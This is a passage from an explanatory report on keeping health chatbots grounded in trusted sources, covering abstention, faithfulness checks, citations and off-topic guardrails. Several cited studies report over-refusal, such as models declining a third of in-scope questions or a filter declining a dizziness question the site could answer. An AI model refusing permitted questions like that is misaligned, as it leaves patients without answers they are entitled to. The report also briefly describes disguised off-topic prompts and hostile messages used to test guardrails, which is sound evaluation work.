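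Retrieval even seemed to make models less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them. Some of that drop is welcome, since the passages allowed it to answer more questions. A result for Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, is more worrying and often quoted in later papers. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions with no context and to 66.1 percent with insufficient context. This comparison supports the claim that weak passages encourage guessing but overstates the effect, because the first percentage covers the whole set of questions and the second covers only those whose passages fell short, which are probably harder.

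Models in that study also answered many questions correctly when the passages lacked enough information, partly by using what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is for a general assistant. But the operator of a chatbot restricted to trusted sources should treat such answers as failures, because nobody has vetted them.

### Does it work to tell the model to abstain?

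The simplest way to get a chatbot to decline questions its sources don't answer is to ask it to in the system prompt. Experiments from 2026 suggest that how well this works depends mostly on how close the passages come to offering an answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested the easiest case, in which the passages are plainly irrelevant to the question. A small version of Llama 3.1 was told to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When given three true passages on unrelated subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs. It knew most of the answers, since it got 83.7 percent right when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. With passages retrieved for each question, it scored only 77.6 percent, because it also abstained when the search missed the right passage. A restricted chatbot should behave this way, but the test covered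 only one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places.

Setiawan's passages were harder to dismiss. Three small models answered general-knowledge questions, each with five passages. In one condition, the passages were the search's best results after Setiawan had removed every one that contained the answer. In another, one of the five gave a false answer. For example, the name Anne Archer replaced that of the singer Tami Lynn in an otherwise unchanged passage. When explicitly told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered 1 percent or less of the questions with the answer missing, but 41.6 percent of those with a misleading passage. In 63 percent of these replies, they repeated the false answer. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient only reduced the share of misleading-passage questions they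 answered to 37.8 percent.

The result fits the definition of sufficiency, because the model is instructed to check whether the passages contain an answer, and the misleading passage does. Setiawan also tried having each model answer from the passages, then again from memory alone, and abstain if the two answers conflicted. That cut the rate to 13.3 percent, but the models then answered only 33.4 percent of the questions for which they had good passages, down from 79.3 percent. It would also mean using the model's memory to check the trusted collection, which a health charity is trying to avoid. The people who look after the collection are better placed to deal with an outdated or altered leaflet.

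Besides missing and misleading passages, a chatbot may face a near miss, a passage that is related to the question but doesn't fully answer it. Chen and colleagues give the example of the question "When was Parasite's director born?" with a passage that names the film's director but gives no birth date. They instructed 12 fairly small models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of 300 questions with insufficient passages, far more than Setiawan's models did in the missing-answer condition. One likely reason is that many of Chen and colleagues' passages contained half of the answer or something that looked like an answer. Another may be that Setiawan's models had to label every reply "answer" or "abstain". Health questions often produce near misses, such as a passage about the right drug but the wrong age group.

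Larger and newer models do better but still make this mistake. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test with deliberately unanswerable questions, Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on 3.7 percent of them without retrieval and on 71.3 percent with it, whereas Joren and colleagues saw retrieval make abstention less common in 2024. Even with retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash failed to abstain on more than a quarter of them. Contradictory passages also cause trouble. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every such task and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest.

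A model that declines more unanswerable questions may also decline more answerable ones. In *DeclineCraft*, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 87.7 percent of unanswerable questions, more than its successor, but it attempted only 78.7 percent of answerable ones, while its successor attempted 95.1 percent. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), three current open models refused 21 to 33 percent of answerable questions under one retrieval set-up, and did better on answerable questions when given the long text instead of selected passages. *MuninAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for research groups, found that two recent Qwen models declined when the right document was missing from the top five results. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. An operator should have a guardrail that replaces empty replies with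 a proper message.

### Checks made before the model answers

A separate program can check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the language model writes a reply. Chen and colleagues built one that combines three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second whether any passage contains a possible answer, and the third comes from a small language model that reads the passages together. The check typically takes 36.5 milliseconds, so a user wouldn't notice it. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, the program scored the sufficient set higher 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading commercial model scored 78.4 percent on the same task.

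The practical gain was smaller. When Chen and colleagues placed the check in front of their 12 models, the share of questions the models answered on insufficient evidence fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent. The share they answered on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1 to 78.3 percent. The charity's table shows the same trade-off, and a model that answers half of the questions it shouldn't is still far from safe. None of the test questions came from a health chatbot, so an operator would have to set the cut-off using its own material.

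Zhang and colleagues put their check even earlier, before the search. A language model sorted questions into those to answer, those to answer with advice to see a professional, and those to decline. It caught all 26 questions that the system was supposed to decline, but also declined 8 of the 66 factual ones. One question it wrongly declined was what to do about dizziness while taking certain heart drugs, even though the website had an answer that the person asking may have needed.

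If the first search doesn't find enough, the software can search again. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a Google product that lists what the first search found and what is still missing, then writes a new search for the missing information. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches for "rashes". They report that it answered 90.1 percent of complicated general-knowledge questions correctly, though the company was testing its own product. Searching again can also make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. In *DeclineCraft*, repeated searching lowered Gemini 3 Flash's correct abstentions from 71.3 to 66.7 percent. For a charity with 300 leaflets, one more search with different words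 is probably enough.

### What a useful "I don't have that" reply contains

The standard reply in Zhang and colleagues' system begins "Sorry, I don't have enough information to answer your question." It then invites the user to try another question and suggests consulting a professional, such as a pharmacist or doctor. This reply is safe, but the user doesn't learn what information was missing or whether rewording the question would help.

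A better reply specifies what the sources don't cover. The chatbot could tell the man with the blood pressure tablets that the charity's leaflets don't cover alcohol with blood pressure medicines but do cover alcohol with diabetes tablets, and give him a link. It could add that a pharmacist can check both if he has the names of his tablets to hand. If the search may have missed a relevant passage, the chatbot can ask him for the name of the medicine or ask him to rephrase the question. It should not add a guess after the apology, because people will remember the guess.

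The wording must also distinguish "our leaflets don't cover this" from "there is no risk" and "there is no such thing". Models sometimes confuse these. In *DeclineCraft*, 32.4 percent of replies to unanswerable questions disputed the premise of the question when the model had no retrieval, and 13.8 percent did so with a single search. Someone who asks about a newly approved drug could be told that it doesn't exist. The operator can avoid this by writing the main sentence of the reply in advance and letting the model fill in only the topic and the link.

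Every such reply is worth recording, without the user's personal details. If forty people in a month ask about beer and blood pressure tablets, the charity's nurses should check whether they already have a leaflet that the search failed to find, and write one if they don't.

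## Do the answers and summaries say what the sources say?

Even when the search finds the right passage, the language model can make mistakes in restating it for the user. An answer is faithful if the passages that the model received support every statement in it. Faithfulness measures agreement with the source, not truth, so a true statement that the model added from memory is unfaithful.

### How a correct passage can lead to a wrong answer

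The diabetes charity's leaflet on alcohol might include this paragraph:

> Gliclazide can cause low blood sugar, and alcohol makes this more likely for up to 24 hours after you drink. If you take gliclazide, it's safer to eat some carbohydrate when you drink and to check your blood sugar before bed. Metformin on its own rarely causes low blood sugar. Low blood sugar can look like drunkenness, so the people you are with need to know that you have diabetes and that they should call 999 if they can't wake you.

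The man who asked about beers might get this summary:

> Diabetes tablets can cause low blood sugar when you drink, for up to 12 hours. Eating something prevents it. Beer is safer than spirits. Check your blood sugar before bed.

It reads well, and someone who hadn't seen the leaflet would have no reason to doubt it.

| In the summary | In the leaflet | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Diabetes tablets" | Gliclazide can cause low blood sugar, but metformin on its own rarely does | Merged population |
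| "up to 12 hours" | Up to 24 hours | Changed number |
| "prevents it" | Advice to eat, with no promise that it works | Stronger conclusion |
| "Beer is safer than spirits" | Nothing about kinds of drink | Added claim |
| "Check your blood sugar before bed" | The same advice, but only for people who take gliclazide | Dropped condition |
| Nothing about companions | Tell them about the diabetes, and they should call 999 if they can't wake you | Dropped warning |

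The wrong number may be the most dangerous of the statements. A man who stops drinking at midnight on Saturday would think himself safe from noon on Sunday, when the leaflet's warning still has twelve hours to run. A sound summary would be:

> If you take gliclazide, alcohol makes low blood sugar more likely for up to 24 hours after you drink. Have some carbohydrate when you drink and check your blood sugar before bed. Metformin on its own rarely causes low blood sugar. Tell the people you're with that you have diabetes, because low blood sugar can look like drunkenness, and ask them to call 999 if they can't wake you.

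This is hardly shorter than the leaflet, because a well-edited paragraph has little to cut. The charity might reasonably wonder why the model should rewrite it.

### Quoting, prewritten answers or rewriting

The safest way to show approved text is to have the model select lines and ordinary code print them. The software numbers the lines of a document and asks the model to reply only with the numbers of the relevant lines. Code then prints those lines, so the model can't add or change a word. Telling the model to copy the relevant sentences is less safe because it can miscopy them.

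Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, tested a chatbot that finds and shows relevant lines from guidelines, with seven doctors and six guidelines from a London hospital. In an automatic test, the chatbot found every line needed to answer the prepared questions (recall 1.00), but more than half of the lines it showed were unnecessary (precision 0.43). For the guideline on hot, swollen joints, precision was 0.10. The doctors got answers to three questions in about 34 seconds on average, compared with 90 seconds when they searched the hospital's intranet.

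The doctors nevertheless found one major omission among 39 answers to set questions, and another when they asked their own questions. The gap may exist because the automatic test ran each request five times, while the doctors' version ran it once.

A chatbot can also quote the wrong passage. In a sample exchange in the paper, the question is how to define a hypertensive emergency, which is very high blood pressure with organ damage. The sample reply is line 1, which defines hypertensive *urgency*, in which the organs are unharmed. The right definition is in line 0. This may only be a slip in preparing the example, but a chatbot that made the same mistake would answer a doctor's question with approved text about a different condition.

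In the team's next, larger study, *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) put 96 questions about acute hospital care to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared several ways of selecting text from guidelines. Three of the researchers, all clinicians, rated the answers from two of these methods. In one, the model chose line numbers, and in the other, it copied the smallest set of sentences that would safely answer the question.

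| Rating of completeness | Line numbers | Smallest set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

An addition here means guideline text that the question didn't call for, not something the model invented. The omissions are more serious. On treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the short version left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the stomach-protecting drug that patients should take alongside the treatment.

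These results are good evidence that asking for the shortest safe answer is risky. They are weaker evidence for using line numbers, because the two methods also came with opposite instructions. The line-number prompt's instruction to choose as many relevant lines as possible, including any the model was unsure about, could alone explain much of the difference. The study also didn't test letting the model rewrite the guideline freely, so it can't show that quoting is better than rewriting.

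Answers made only of quotations can be hard to read. On long national guidelines, the line-number method with GPT-5-mini produced answers averaging 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor can skim such a reply for the relevant dose, but a worried patient may give up on it. The method suits patient leaflets better, since they are short and already in plain language. Even then, a chatbot that only quotes can't explain a word the user doesn't know, translate the answer or connect two leaflets. It can also quote an instruction without its condition. For example, the model might select "Check your blood sugar before bed" from a leaflet and leave out the first half of the sentence, which says when the advice applies. The hospital team reduced this problem in their first study by adding the section's name to every line.

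Another option is to write the answers in advance and have the software select from them. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that works this way. JEM matches what a user types to one of a set of expected requests, each of which starts a scripted conversation. Users can also choose from menus. The scripts cover subjects such as warning signs and how to seek help, and there are ten short exercises, including one in mindful breathing. Parents, health professionals and young people with experience of body image problems or eating disorders helped to design JEM.

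Because JEM doesn't generate text, it can't make up a diet tip or leave out a warning that's in a script. But it is less flexible, since staff have to anticipate each question and write the reply. When nothing matches, JEM replies, "I'm just a simple bot", suggests the menu buttons and gives contacts for crisis services. It can also match a message to the wrong script and give the user sound advice on a different topic.

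People still used JEM, which had 6,862 sessions in Australia and 1,332 in Canada in its first six months in each country. Sessions averaged about six interactions in Australia and four in Canada. Users rated their satisfaction at 76.1 out of 100 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada. These ratings come from only 230 people, who chose to fill in a survey, and users who left in frustration were probably less likely to do so. The study didn't test whether users would have been more satisfied with a chatbot that writes its own replies.

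*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a compromise for a menstrual health chatbot. Each passage in the chatbot's collection is one question with a gynaecologist-validated answer, and the language model writes its reply from the pairs that the search finds. The model has less to misread in a short, self-contained answer than in a page of guideline. A one-week pilot with seven people and 130 messages found no invented or harmful replies, but it didn't test the one-pair passages, which the team introduced afterwards.

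Letting the model rewrite the source text gives the most natural conversation. The model can shorten a paragraph, swap "carbohydrate" for "bread or crisps", and reply in another language. But each answer is then new text that nobody has reviewed. An operator can mix the methods. The charity, for example, could let the model rewrite general explanations but have the software insert doses, time limits and emergency instructions word for word.

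### Checking an answer claim by claim

An operator who lets the model rewrite needs a way to measure how faithful the results are. Comparing the embeddings of the answer and the passage won't do, because "up to 12 hours" and "up to 24 hours" have nearly the same embedding. The usual method splits the answer into separate statements and tests each one against the passages. The checker asks whether a reader could infer the statement from the passages alone. The score is then

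faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

The faulty summary about alcohol splits into five statements: diabetes tablets can cause low blood sugar when you drink, the risk lasts up to 12 hours, eating prevents it, beer is safer than spirits, and you should check your blood sugar before bed. The leaflet doesn't support the first four. A lenient checker would accept the bedtime advice and score the summary 1/5, or 0.20, while a strict one would reject that advice too, because it leaves out a condition, and give 0. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the checkers were equally strict and split the answers in the same way.

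People can do this checking, but it is slow, so researchers often use a second language model instead. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, used one to test a RAG system for clinicians. The system answers from 300 guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets national guidance for the health service. The guidelines average 9,611 words, and the software split them into 10,195 passages, breaking at headings where possible and joining very short sections to their neighbours.

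The team tested the search with 7,901 questions, each written by a language model from one of the passages. Keyword search put the right passage first for 48.2 percent of the questions, and the best embedding model did so for 71.8 percent. Combining the two and adding a reranker raised this to 81.0 percent, and the right passage was among the first ten for 99.1 percent. Before reranking, the combination had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right passage's position) of 0.814. As with the heart failure website's questions, the wording probably makes the search look better than it would with real users.

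For the answers, the team prepared 70 questions by hand and gave each model the ten best passages. GPT-4.1-Mini then did the claim-by-claim checking.

| Model | Faithfulness without passages | Faithfulness with ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| O4-Mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3 percent when it could search the NICE website instead. Meditron3-8B, a small model with extra medical training, scored 43.0 percent when it was given no passages.

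The scores with passages are impressive. A statement can be true and still be absent from the guideline, so O4-Mini's score without passages doesn't mean that it got two thirds of its facts wrong, though Lewis and colleagues treat low scores as a sign of hallucination. The gain from adding passages therefore measures how much closer the models stayed to NICE's text, not how much more accurate they became. Staying close to the text is what the operator of a restricted chatbot wants. The checker also graded answers from the model it runs on and from closely related models, which may have raised those models' scores.

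The checker made mistakes too. O4-Mini's lowest-scoring answer, about thyroid tests for adults, scored 0.857, which is what an answer gets if one statement in seven fails. The checking model rejected a correct statement because the guideline's indentation made the supporting instruction look as if it applied only to children. This lowered the score by only a fraction of a point, but the same layout could lead an answering model to give adults the wrong advice. An operator can prevent this by turning nested bullet points into full sentences that name the group each instruction applies to before storing them.

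The same check can run as a guardrail on live answers. If a statement fails, the software can have the model try again or show the original paragraph. The user waits a little longer, and the operator pays for another call to a model.

### What a citation proves

The page linked under an answer may cover the subject without containing the claim, or may support one sentence but not the next. To check citations properly, someone has to open each source and compare it with the statement it accompanies. They should also count the statements that have no citation. Otherwise, a chatbot that cites one sentence correctly and leaves nine without a source could get a perfect score.

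Kelly (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, checked where each answer came from. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, had three documents: a booklet for patients and two guides for professionals. Under its system prompt, it had to end each reply by citing the document, section and page. If the documents didn't contain the answer, it had to warn the user that the information came from its general knowledge and might not be clinically valid. Two diabetes specialists agreed on a rating for each of 44 answers, and a researcher looked up the sources.

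The chatbot cited its documents in 32 answers. The citation was correct in 30 of these, and in the other two it gave the right document but the wrong page or section. An operator can avoid that error by having the software add the link from the passage's stored record, so the model doesn't have to write page numbers. The specialists rated 30 of the 32 answers fully appropriate and two partly appropriate.

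One of the two was about diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. The cited page correctly explained that high blood sugar may come without ketones when it develops gradually, and named this different condition, non-ketotic hyperglycaemia, in brackets. The chatbot merged the two conditions and wrote that ketoacidosis itself "may not always be accompanied by ketones". The specialists pointed out that ketoacidosis always involves ketones. A reader who followed the citation would have found nearly the same words and might well have taken them as confirmation. An automatic checker might also have passed the answer.

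For the other 12 questions, the chatbot used its general knowledge. Six of those answers were fully appropriate, five were partly appropriate and one was inappropriate. The inappropriate answer explained how an insulin pump differs from an artificial pancreas, a distinction that the specialists considered out of date because most pumps now do both jobs. Questions that leaflets don't cover may also be harder, so the use of general knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results are a reason for a chatbot to decline questions that its documents don't answer, rather than answer them with a disclaimer. Overall, 36 of the 44 answers were fully appropriate.

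The specialists also simulated a consultation by asking the chatbot 16 questions that a newly diagnosed patient might ask. All 16 answers were fully appropriate and came from the documents. Kelly found the patient booklet especially useful as a source because it was organised around the questions patients ask.

### What faithfulness scores miss

Faithfulness scores count only what is in the answer. Suppose the charity's chatbot replies, "If you take gliclazide, alcohol makes low blood sugar more likely for up to 24 hours. Metformin on its own rarely causes it." The leaflet supports both statements, so the reply scores 2/2, or 1.00, even though it leaves out the leaflet's advice to eat, the bedtime check and the instruction to call 999. A model can improve its score by writing less, since a shorter answer has fewer statements that might be unsupported.

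In the NICE study, seven clinicians read two of the models' answers to the same 70 questions. They found no completely wrong answers, and average accuracy was 96.6 percent for O4-Mini and 98.7 percent for GPT-4.1. But on average, each clinician judged 3.0 of O4-Mini's answers and 1.0 of GPT-4.1's unsafe, even though O4-Mini had the highest faithfulness score of all the models. The unsafe answers were mostly incomplete, such as one that left out some of the criteria for cancer screening. Lewis and colleagues suggest that models without a separate reasoning stage may be better suited to health care, but the clinicians compared only one model of each kind.

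A similar gap appears in *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*. A senior specialist rated 91 of 104 answers correct, but only 72 complete. Six were potentially harmful. One of those contained a false statement about reimbursement, and two answers about the drug abemaciclib omitted information, such as its use before menopause. Most incomplete answers were not dangerous, so an operator needs to know which omissions could cause harm.

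Scoring faithfulness to the sources separately from other qualities helps developers see what to fix. Vira Health, a digital health company, built a chatbot that answers questions about the menopause from position statements by The Menopause Society. The abstract of a conference talk, *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence chatbot for menopause information* (Handy, 2024), gives four scores, each out of 5. Faithfulness to the statements averaged 4.43, relevance to the question 4.59, clinical correctness 4.44 and harmfulness 4.93, where 5 means no harm. A faithful but incorrect answer suggests a problem with the source, while a correct but unfaithful one suggests that the model is answering from memory.

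ZenML's *Building and Evaluating a RAG-based Menopause Information Chatbot*, a summary of a talk by Handy, describes the test in more detail. It used 40 questions, which GPT-4 drafted and two clinicians revised. GPT-4 also wrote the answers, so the team chose a model from another company, Claude 2.1, to grade them alongside the clinicians. Claude and the clinicians largely agreed on relevance and harm, but Claude gave lower marks for faithfulness. They also disagreed on correctness, where Claude may have penalised small differences in wording. The team then used claim-by-claim checking, which put faithfulness at 95 percent.

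If a typical answer has ten statements, that figure amounts to about one unsupported statement in every two answers. One clinician also considered one answer moderately harmful, which the average harmfulness score doesn't show. None of the four scores measures completeness directly, although a clinician may well mark an answer as harmful because a warning is missing.

The charity can measure completeness by counting how many essential points a reply or summary includes. For the alcohol paragraph, a nurse might list six: the 24-hour risk with gliclazide, the carbohydrate, the bedtime check, the exception for metformin, telling companions, and when to call 999. The short reply covers two of the six, or 33 percent, and the sound summary covers all of them. But someone who asks only whether metformin causes low blood sugar doesn't need advice about a night out, so the nurse should mark the points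 that must appear whenever the chatbot discusses drinking. The software can store those points with the passage and add them in their approved wording if the model leaves them out.

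## How are questions outside the topic recognised and turned away?

A language model on a diabetes charity's website can write a sonnet, debug a spreadsheet or explain a tenancy agreement. The distance limit on the search will stop some of these requests, but a limit loose enough for patients' real questions also admits some unrelated to diabetes. Operators can therefore add a separate check that each question is on topic.

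A question is off topic if it falls outside the subject the operator has set. Knee surgery is off topic for the diabetes charity but not for an orthopaedic department. An on-topic question may still have no answer in the collection, such as one about a diabetes drug approved last week. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision about whether the collection can support an answer from the decision about whether the operator's rules allow one.

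### Where the edge lies

Suppose the charity describes its scope as "living with diabetes, for adults in the UK". A request for a poem about autumn is clearly outside that scope, but other requests are harder to classify.

Some questions are hard to classify as on or off topic for a diabetes charity's chatbot. A woman might write that she has been depressed since her diagnosis. Depression is a separate illness, but the charity probably has a leaflet on coping with the news, and she would have good reason to feel rebuffed if the chatbot sent her away. The chatbot also has to check for distress before it checks the topic, or it may turn away someone in danger. A man might ask about steroid tablets for his asthma. Asthma is off topic, but steroids can raise blood sugar, so part of his question is within the charity's remit. Someone else might ask about disability benefits, which the charity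 may mention on one page without being able to advise on a claim. A father with diabetes might want a rhyme to help him remember his evening blood sugar check, which is on topic, although writing rhymes may be outside the chatbot's role.

The charity's staff have to settle such cases themselves, and write down the tasks the chatbot should do as well as the subjects it covers. Software can't reliably judge whether a question is in scope if two of the charity's nurses can't agree on it.

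### Telling the model to stay on topic

The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 imaginary assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't do, and a standard reply to off-topic questions. In English, every assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects. A language model then rewrote the exam questions to look as if they were within the assistant's scope. For the charity's chatbot, a disguised algebra problem might be about sharing out test strips.

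| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions declined | Disguised off-topic questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The instruction worked very well with the best models of 2025 and badly with some of the small, cheap ones that a charity might be tempted to use. Few patients will disguise an algebra problem, so the last column matters less to a charity than to a bank. The first column is more worrying because GPT-4o mini turned away more than a third of the questions it was meant to answer, a problem known as over-refusal.

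Longer system prompts generally led models to refuse more off-topic questions, but some models also accepted fewer in-scope ones. With only the first paragraph of the prompt, Mistral (24B) accepted 90.6 percent of in-scope questions and declined 6.8 percent of disguised off-topic ones. With all eight paragraphs, it accepted 71.7 percent and declined 76.6 percent. Lei and colleagues call the effect on in-scope questions marginal, which is fair for some of their models but hardly for this one.

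In the same study, a reminder added after each question told the model to go back to the system prompt. Llama 3.3 then declined 85.4 percent of the disguised questions, up from 4.2 percent, and still accepted nearly all of the in-scope ones. The same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7 to 56.6 percent, so an operator can't assume that wording that helped one model will suit another.

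### Word lists and similarity scores

A word list blocks any message that contains a listed word. The cervical cancer chatbot, for example, lists 19 off-topic words. Lists are fast and easy to inspect, but they work poorly in health, where legitimate questions often contain alarming words. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models for healthcare, includes instructions for writing safe questions that a crude filter might block, with phrases such as "kill cancer cells" and "opioid use for palliative care". If the charity blocked "overdose", it would turn away a user who had just taken too much insulin. Lists also miss words their makers didn't think of, so a block on "poem" lets through a request for a limerick.

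Another simple method is to compare the embedding of the question with that of the system prompt, and decline to answer if the two are too far apart. In a test from Singapore, this caught only 42 percent of off-topic questions. One likely reason is that a system prompt contains rules about tone and format as well as a subject, and few questions resemble that mixture.

### A classifier trained on invented questions

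A classifier is a small model that sorts texts into categories, and it normally learns from real examples. A new chatbot has no users yet, so there are no real off-topic questions to train the classifier on. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency used a language model to generate the examples instead.

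They treat the task as a function, *F*(*S*, *U*), where *S* is the system prompt and *U* is the user's message. The function equals 1 if *U* is off topic for *S*, and 0 otherwise. Because the system prompt is an input, the same classifier can serve many chatbots. It should flag a question about income tax when given the diabetes charity's prompt, but not when given a tax office's.

GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, balanced between on-topic and off-topic. The team varied the subject, length and language, and added random words to the instructions so the results would differ. They then trained two small models on some of the pairs. The cross-encoder processes the system prompt and message together, like a reranker, while the bi-encoder first turns each into an embedding. Each model gives the probability that the message is off topic, and the operator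 chooses the cut-off. The agency, which has used the classifiers internally since September 2024, typically sets it between 0.4 and 0.6.

The team tested these and other methods on 17,201 further pairs. Here recall is the share of off-topic messages that a method catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

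| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder trained on the pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder trained on the pairs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to decline | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The gap between 0.99 and 0.95 would matter on a real website, where most questions are on topic. Suppose the charity receives 10,000 messages a month and 500 are off topic. If half of the test pairs were off topic, as in the full set, the cross-encoder's scores mean that it would catch 495 of the 500 and wrongly turn away about 95 on-topic messages. GPT-4o with its instruction would catch 485 and wrongly turn away about 590, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

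Both classifiers would probably do worse in real use. The same model wrote the training and test pairs, and many of its off-topic messages were as obvious as a request for a Python program. The classifiers also did well on pairs written by other language models, but on JailbreakBench, an outside collection of harmless and harmful requests, the cross-encoder's F1 fell to 0.72 and the bi-encoder's to 0.83. That test is somewhat unfair because the team matched each request with a random system prompt, and even a harmless request will usually be off topic for a random prompt.

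Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA made the comparison more directly in *CantTalkAboutThis*, by inserting off-topic messages into conversations with banking chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo turned away 74.0 percent of the messages it had written itself, but only 52.5 percent of those written by two human experts. For a model trained to stay on topic, the rate fell from 99.2 to 74.7 percent. Two thirds of the machine-written messages broke the rule on permitted subjects, compared with one third of the human-written ones, which tended to stay closer to the conversation. In the paper's example, a customer who has just booked a flight to Miami might ask for a good book, which is easy to spot as off-topic, or for the best beaches near Miami, which is harder to spot. The human test covered only 20 conversations, but it suggests that the charity's own test set should include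 fewer requests for poems and more questions about steroids for asthma.

### A second model as judge

An operator can also ask a second language model whether each message is in scope. GPT-4o mini did this well on the Singapore team's invented pairs. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested GPT-4o on messages that real people had sent to VIRA, a public chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines that had received a wave of hostile messages linked to the forum 4chan. They compared GPT-4o with a small embedding-based classifier on 150 vaccine questions, which GPT-4o had reworded, and 150 of the 4chan messages.

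GPT-4o accepted 126 of the 150 vaccine questions and rejected 89 of the 150 hostile messages. The classifier accepted 134 of the questions but rejected only 48 of the messages, although it had been right about 94 percent of the time on tidier data. Some of the apparent misses may not be errors, since Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the collection could answer some of the 4chan messages. Still, neither method came close to the scores that researchers report for invented questions.

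The judge took about 3.2 seconds per message, while the classifier took tens of microseconds, not counting the time to compute the embedding. An operator could use both, sending a message to the judge only when the classifier's score is near the cut-off. Chua and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement and recommend retraining the classifier on real questions once the chatbot has received some.

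### When the subject changes mid-conversation

A check that uses only the latest message can't determine whether "What about my wife?" is on topic. The question is on topic if it follows one about diabetes and diet, but not if it follows one about parking permits. The Singapore team left longer conversations to future work.

Giving the model the whole conversation helps only if it notices where the subject changes. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models whether each new message changed the subject or continued it. On conversations made of factual questions, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 0.97 for spotting changes, while GPT-4o had 0.70 and a small Llama 3.1 had 0.62. Most models did worse when the change came later. The small Llama also marked earlier messages as relevant at 88 percent of the changes, sometimes when it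 had recognised the change. In a RAG chatbot, that mistake could put diabetes into a search about something else. The chatbot must also judge whether the new subject is in scope, as it may be when a user moves from foot care to holiday insurance.

Gradual drift is harder to catch than a sudden change. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) describes a method that checks each new sentence, whether from the user or the chatbot, against the conversation so far. This should catch a sudden change, such as a customer going from refunds to ordering a pizza. But the method assumes that everything before the new sentence was on topic, so a conversation could move from diabetic diets to weight loss, gym routines and then bodybuilding drugs without any single step looking large. Also comparing each message with the operator's stated scope would reduce that risk.

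Answering one off-topic question may make a chatbot more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues tested an assistant for staff questions by having it answer one disguised off-topic question, then asking it plain off-topic ones. With Llama 3.3, the assistant declined 53.0 percent of the plain questions, down from 99.6 percent. With Gemma 3 (27B), it showed no such fall on plain questions but became much worse at declining disguised ones. If a guardrail catches an off-topic exchange only after the chatbot has answered, the software should probably remove that exchange from the history sent to the model.

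### A hospital assistant with a perfect score

AIVA, an assistant from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, answers questions from patients recovering from surgery. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its trusted collection covers 20 common subjects, such as wound care and driving. Separate checks filter out non-medical questions and detect emergencies. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (2025) reports a test with 750 simulated questions (250 questions, each worded three ways). Of these, 600 were within scope, 120 were out of scope and 30 described emergencies such as uncontrolled bleeding.

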